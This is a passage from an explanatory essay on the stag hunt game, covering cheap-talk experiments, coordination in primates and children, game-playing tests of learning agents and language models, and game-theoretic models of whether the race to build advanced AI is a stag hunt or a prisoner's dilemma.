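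Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a message believable. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once she thought the listener believed it. Artemis's promise passes this test, because stag is her best choice if she expects Calliope to hunt stag. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise fails this second test. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talking would still do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate.

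Farrell suggested in 1988 that it matters whether a player speaks before or after deciding what to do. If Artemis has already decided to hunt hare, she has a clear motive to mislead Calliope. If she speaks before deciding, she may expect Calliope to believe her and therefore choose to keep her word.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play stag hunts in which one player in each pair could mark his intended action on a slip of paper, either before or after choosing it. Hunting stag together paid each player 90. Hare paid 80 if the other player chose stag and 70 if he chose hare. A lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game, so the confidence a player needed in the other's choosing stag to make stag worthwhile ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message to see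 whether people simply felt bound by what they had written.

| | Sender promised to cooperate | Sender kept the promise | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When senders wrote their message before choosing a move, Aumann's prediction failed. Almost all of them promised to hunt stag, almost all kept the promise, and their partners trusted them, even when a lone stag hunter got nothing. The written promise did little by itself to bind senders, since they broke it nine times in ten in the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking it earned them more.

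When senders chose their action first, most still promised stag, but in 43 percent of those cases they had already chosen hare. The receivers knew the order of events, and only 57 percent chose stag after a promise. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost all the time, two soon gave it up, and two were still divided after ten rounds. On the strictest statistical test, Charness couldn't distinguish these results from those without messages. The results therefore give Aumann's argument some support when the speaker has already chosen an action.

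Promises have also helped in other experiments, but less. When Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton let both players send messages in a game with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, the share of stag choices rose only from 19 to 42 percent. Charness used the same payoffs with his one-way written messages, and 90 percent of choices were stag. The difference might come from having one sender instead of two, from using paper instead of a computer, or from what the students in each group expected of one another.

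### Monkeys, chimpanzees and children

Human players normally have the rules explained to them, which makes it hard to compare them with other animals. Sarah Brosnan and colleagues (2011) therefore gave capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and people a stag hunt using procedures as similar as possible. The species differed less than one might have expected, and people who played without the usual explanations didn't behave as people typically do in such games. Some of the human advantage in ordinary experiments may therefore come from the instructions.

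Shona Duguid and colleagues (2014) compared how chimpanzees and young children coordinate. When the hare was worth little and each player could easily see the other's actions, pairs of both species got the stag in more than 90 percent of trials. When the researchers made the hare more valuable and the partner harder to see, the chimpanzees became less successful, but the children kept succeeding by communicating more often and more specifically.

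Chimpanzees can coordinate on the better outcome without anything like a promise if the risk is low and they can watch each other. The children's messages seem to have served the same purpose as watching did in the easier version. But the harder version changed both the risk and how well partners could see each other, so we can't tell from the comparison which change the chimpanzees found difficult.

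### Learning agents and language models

Before language models, researchers mostly studied AI agents that learned a game by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such agents easily get stuck hunting hare. Early in training, the partner's behavior is still erratic, so attempts to hunt stag often fail and the agent learns to avoid them.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed that agents reach stag more often if they also value their partner's reward. Making only one agent in a group do this can help, and can leave that agent better off. In our 4, 3, 0 game, an agent that gives equal weight to its own and its partner's payoffs values a shared stag at 8, a shared hare hunt at 6, and hunting different animals at 3. It needs to be only 37.5 percent confident that its partner will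 hunt stag, down from 75 percent, so it keeps trying stag with partners that a selfish agent would give up on.

A language model doesn't need to learn the game this way, because researchers can describe it in the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two stag hunts. In the standard version, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if the other player also hunts hare. The riskier version adds 1 to every payoff except the 0, so hunting stag is the better choice only if a player is more than three-quarters confident that the other will do the same, up from two-thirds.

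The models differed most in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can take advantage of another's cooperation. Cooperation in those games ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did. In six coordination games, including the stag hunts, the models' average scores were much closer together, between 0.62 and 0.85. The score is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match, so a pair that always hunts hare scores as well as a pair that always hunts stag, and similar scores don't show that the models were equally willing to hunt stag.

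In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100. Some models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, which makes cooperation attractive when the score is high.

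Five of the models also played a stag hunt in which hare always paid 3 and a lone stag hunter got 0. They mostly hunted stag even without a similarity score, so a high score could raise the rate only slightly, but a low score made them choose hare more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at any score below 80 percent than with no score, though never less than half the time.

Information about similarity can thus provide or remove assurance, but models sometimes act on it even when it is meaningless. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded to high similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. An agent that did the same in a stag hunt could trust a partner for no good reason.

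In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which the agents' public reports were unreliable. They tested seven models, with up to five agents running the same model in each group. The agents chose in turn, and each announced its choice with a short reason. An agent that hunted stag got 4 if enough others joined in and 0 otherwise, while one that hunted hare always got 2. For some agents, the program secretly reversed both the announcement and the action.

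In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, 97 percent of hunts succeeded when the program reversed one agent's choices, but only 12 percent did when it reversed four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals, because if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one is left hunting it. The models' own willingness to hunt stag fell much less, and even with four agents reversed, at least three agents originally chose stag in 78 percent of hunts. Hunting stag was also worthwhile for an agent that thought each of the others had only about a 39 percent chance of doing so, if they acted independently.

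The experiment provides less evidence about lying, because the program changed the action along with the announcement, so each announcement matched what the agent did. To test whether the kind of promise that worried Aumann misleads models, researchers would have to let an agent announce stag and then hunt hare.

### From prompts to deployed agents

All three of these studies give the payoffs in the prompt, which is a good way to test how a model reasons about a known game and how its choices change when one detail changes. But an agent that negotiates a joint purchase for a company, for example, has no payoff table. It has to work out what a failed deal would cost its client, what the other side wants and whether the other side can deliver. If it misjudges any of these, it might mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse, even if it plays both perfectly when a prompt describes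 them.

The wording of the prompt can also change the answer. When Kundu and colleagues described partners in the prisoner's dilemma as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Google's Gemma 4 stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, although the information was equivalent. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and the goals given to the models but didn't do so on a large scale. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time, while its later small model, GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 1.5 percent of the time.

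## Are arms races, including the race to build advanced AI, stag hunts?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz brought Rousseau's hunt into the study of war. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he argues that because no higher authority enforces agreements between states, they end up in wars that most of them would rather avoid. Waltz also adds a doubt about the other hunters that Rousseau left out. Waltz's hunter knows he would do better in the long run by staying at his post, but also sees that if he ignores the hare, the next man may chase it and leave him with nothing.

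An arms race is a stag hunt only if a state would give up its weapons once it was certain that its rivals had none. The lack of a common authority doesn't show which game states are playing, because it makes agreements hard to enforce in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes states for which an arms race is a stag hunt. They like mutual disarmament best, followed by being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms race, and lastly being the only disarmed state. Such a state may still arm because another government might misread the situation, give in to temptation or distrust a third country. Its weapons then alarm its neighbours, who can't be sure that it bought them out of fear. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer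 make other states less safe.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The balance between attack and defence changes the payoffs. Suppose mutual disarmament is worth 4, being armed is worth 3 whatever the other state does, and being the only disarmed state is worth 0. Each state then needs to be at least 75 percent confident that the other will disarm before it disarms itself. If defence is easy, a state that disarms alone can hold out while it catches up, which might raise its payoff from 0 to 2 and lower the required confidence to 50 percent. If attack is easy, an armed state can take what a disarmed neighbour owns, which might raise the payoff for being the only armed state from 3 to 3.8 and the required confidence to about 94 percent. If that payoff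 rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones mainly affects how confident states can be about each other's intentions. A state that only wants to be safe can build fortifications, which threaten nobody, and its neighbours can learn something about its plans from what it builds. If the same weapons serve both purposes, a state that arms out of fear looks just like an aggressive one. Jervis thinks the most dangerous situation is one where attack has the advantage and states can't distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Governments' beliefs about whether attack has the advantage also matter. Before 1914 many European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and planned accordingly, although the war then showed how strong defence was.

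Building a weapon and using it can also be different games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) gives an example in which nuclear weapons cost 1 to build and allow a state that has them to take 2 from one that doesn't. A state then gets 1 if only it builds them, 0 if neither does, −1 if both do and −2 if only the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both states are armed and able to retaliate, a state's payoffs might be 0 if neither strikes, −2 if only it strikes, −4 if both strike and −5 if only the other strikes. This is a stag hunt in which cooperation is fairly easy, because a state does better by holding its fire as long as it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same.

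### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a treaty to restrain the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would be very unstable. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he thinks breaking out of the treaty would be too easy, and states would have too strong an incentive to do it and too much fear that their rivals would. If the incentive remains when a state is sure that its rivals will comply, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but fear alone could wreck the treaty even in a stag hunt.

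*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the incentive to accelerate. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop it, and each chooses a careful approach or a faster one that neglects risk. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to come first, but if either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

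Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a fast one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff by 2, before counting the danger. If the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 1 whenever either accelerates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers them by 3, the game is a stag hunt, and each country needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will be careful for being careful to be worthwhile. So despite its title, the paper supports either description, depending on how dangerous acceleration is.

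*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse in Root's models, but adding shared existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

Some writers call an arms race a stag hunt without ruling out a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt because countries can gain more by cooperating than by working alone. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would still need to show that a country does worse by exploiting a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it.

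### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show this using the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others and that governments know it. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres or steal the research before the project was finished. An AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every military would also leave its developers little time to learn to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

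Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would hold back if it believed that its rivals would too. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. (The published table seems to have the 2 and the 0 swapped, which would make cooperation the best choice even against a defector.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice.

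They also show how a state that doesn't want to dominate anyone could decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. Racing is then the safer choice. If the United States thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent, it would do better to hold back.

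The AI race is a stag hunt only if the danger affects even a state that races alone. If the danger arises only when both states race, it makes mutual racing worse, but each state would still be tempted to race if the other paused. A state racing alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Concentration of power is a less clear case, because it is bad for the country but might appeal to the people who would hold the power, and they may be the ones deciding whether to race.

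Leaders may have other private reasons to race. A commenter on Papenhausen's post points out that superintelligence could let a leader live almost forever rather than die of old age. Papenhausen doubts that government leaders take this into account but thinks the heads of AI companies might.

Commercial incentives can also restore the temptation to accelerate alone. In another version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries keep earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, nine rounds pass on average before it does. In the example above, where the danger reduces payoffs by 3, the stag hunt then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if a country earns just 0.12 more per round by accelerating alone than by being careful.

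### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

In Papenhausen's model of the race, two sides each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets 0. If either races, one side builds a superintelligence. That side loses control of it with probability *q*, and then both sides get −*D*. Otherwise, the side that built it gets *W* and the other gets −*W*. A side that races alone always builds it, and if both race, each has an even chance of doing so. The table gives one side's payoffs, with examples for *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

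| Outcome | Payoff | If *q* is 5% | If *q* is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side races alone | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | 5 | −5 |
| Both race | −*qD* | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| This side pauses alone | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −14 | −22 |

If the chance of catastrophe, *q*, is 5 percent, racing is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent, each side would rather pause if the other does, so it is a stag hunt. The game changes when *q* passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent here, but it would be 1 percent if *D* were 99 times *W* and 50 percent if the two were equal.

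Papenhausen was answering a social media post by Hunter Ash, who argued that holding back is too risky for a country unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. In the model, this is true only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The commenter who brought up living almost forever thinks someone might value the outcomes that way, since a winner could use the resources of much of the universe for its own purposes, but doubts that real decision-makers reason like this.

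Papenhausen concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible in game-theoretic terms whenever the race is a stag hunt. But each side may still need to be very confident that the other will pause. Papenhausen doesn't calculate how confident, but the payoffs imply that a side should pause only if it puts the probability above (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. With *D* = 9*W*, this threshold is nearly 100 percent when *q* is just above 10 percent. It falls to about 75 percent, the same as for our hunters, when *q* is 13 percent, and to about 63 percent when *q* is 15 percent. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only when *q* exceeds 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*), or about 18 percent.

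Papenhausen notes that Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. If the risk is 10 percent and *D* is 9*W*, the race is right at the edge of being a prisoner's dilemma.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The model assumes that both sides agree on *q*. If one side thinks it is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 15, the first will race regardless and the second should race in response. Even if each side's separate estimate of the danger is only slightly inaccurate, van Damme and Carlsson's argument about hares applies. A side that estimates just over 10 percent has to worry that the other's estimate is just under 10. The same reasoning repeats for higher estimates up to about 18 percent, so both sides race if their estimates are below that level.

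Papenhausen points out that the size of the loss from being beaten doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt. But a larger loss raises how confident a player must be that the other will pause. If being beaten is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at *q* = 15 percent rises from 63 to 77 percent. So Ash's fear of losing can still prevent a pause.

The side that is ahead needs more confidence that its rival will pause, because it gives up more if it pauses alone. If one side would win four races in five, it needs to be about 73 percent confident to pause, while its rival needs to be only about 40 percent confident. This fits an argument in Lawfare that the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes.

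A pause is harder to achieve with more players. If a side needs to be 63 percent confident that all its rivals will pause, and it has three rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 86 percent confident that each one will.

The assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe matters most. Papenhausen acknowledges that if the loser's AI can also cause one, pausing may be best even against a rival who races. In the extreme case, each side's AI has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever finishes first. With *D* = 9*W*, racing against a racer then stops being worthwhile once *q* is above about 11 percent, because the danger added by a second project outweighs its benefit. The game is therefore a stag hunt only when *q* is between 10 and about 11 percent. Below that range each side should race, and above it each should pause, whatever the other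 does. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for selfish reasons.

### The debate over a pause in 2026

These questions became more practical in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. That can be true in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

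Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China would refuse a deal that left it permanently in second place. Papenhausen's model leaves this problem out by giving both sides 0 from a pause. At *q* = 15 percent, racing alone is worth −5, so if China valued permanent second place at −6, it would rather race against a paused United States than join the pause. Losing the race to a controlled American superintelligence would be worse for China than either, at −10. Reassuring China that the United States would keep its word wouldn't help, because China would object to the terms themselves.

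Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. In the model, such a threat could work by making it less attractive for China to race alone. Better terms could also work, by making the pause worth more to China.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, comes closest to describing a stag hunt. She writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow down specified work when those signs appear. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is the better strategy.

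*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) is more pessimistic about slowing the race but argues that the two countries can still make it safer.

### What verification can do

In a stag hunt, verification can be enough by itself, even if it is imperfect. Suppose *q* is 15 percent and a side thinks there is an even chance that its rival has really paused. Inspectors never raise false alarms and would find a secret project 60 percent of the time. If they report finding nothing, the side should be about 71 percent confident that its rival has paused, which is above the 63 percent it needs. If *q* were 11 percent, the side would need to be about 90 percent confident, and the inspectors would have to find almost nine in ten secret projects.

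In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that is certain its rival has paused still does better by racing, gaining 5 at *q* = 5 percent. Verification therefore helps only if the rival can respond when it discovers cheating. Suppose a rival that discovers a secret project in time can rejoin the race on equal terms. The cheater then gets −4.5, as when both race, instead of 5. If the chance of discovery is above about 53 percent, cheating is worse on average than pausing, and the game becomes a stag hunt. As in the repeated games described earlier, the threat of losing the other side's cooperation removes the temptation to cheat, but each side still has to trust the other to begin with.

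Aschenbrenner's objection therefore depends heavily on timing. If a state can gain an unbeatable lead before anyone notices, its rival can't respond. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because a superintelligence project would currently need huge data centres that other countries could see. But they admit that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

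States may also refuse inspections that could expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal such secrets. The problem is worst for technology that countries use widely for both civilian and military purposes, when the two are hard to tell apart. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They think one limited to superintelligence projects has better prospects, especially if countries keep the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military AI. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) also supports limits on frontier development, which they say countries and independent auditors can verify.
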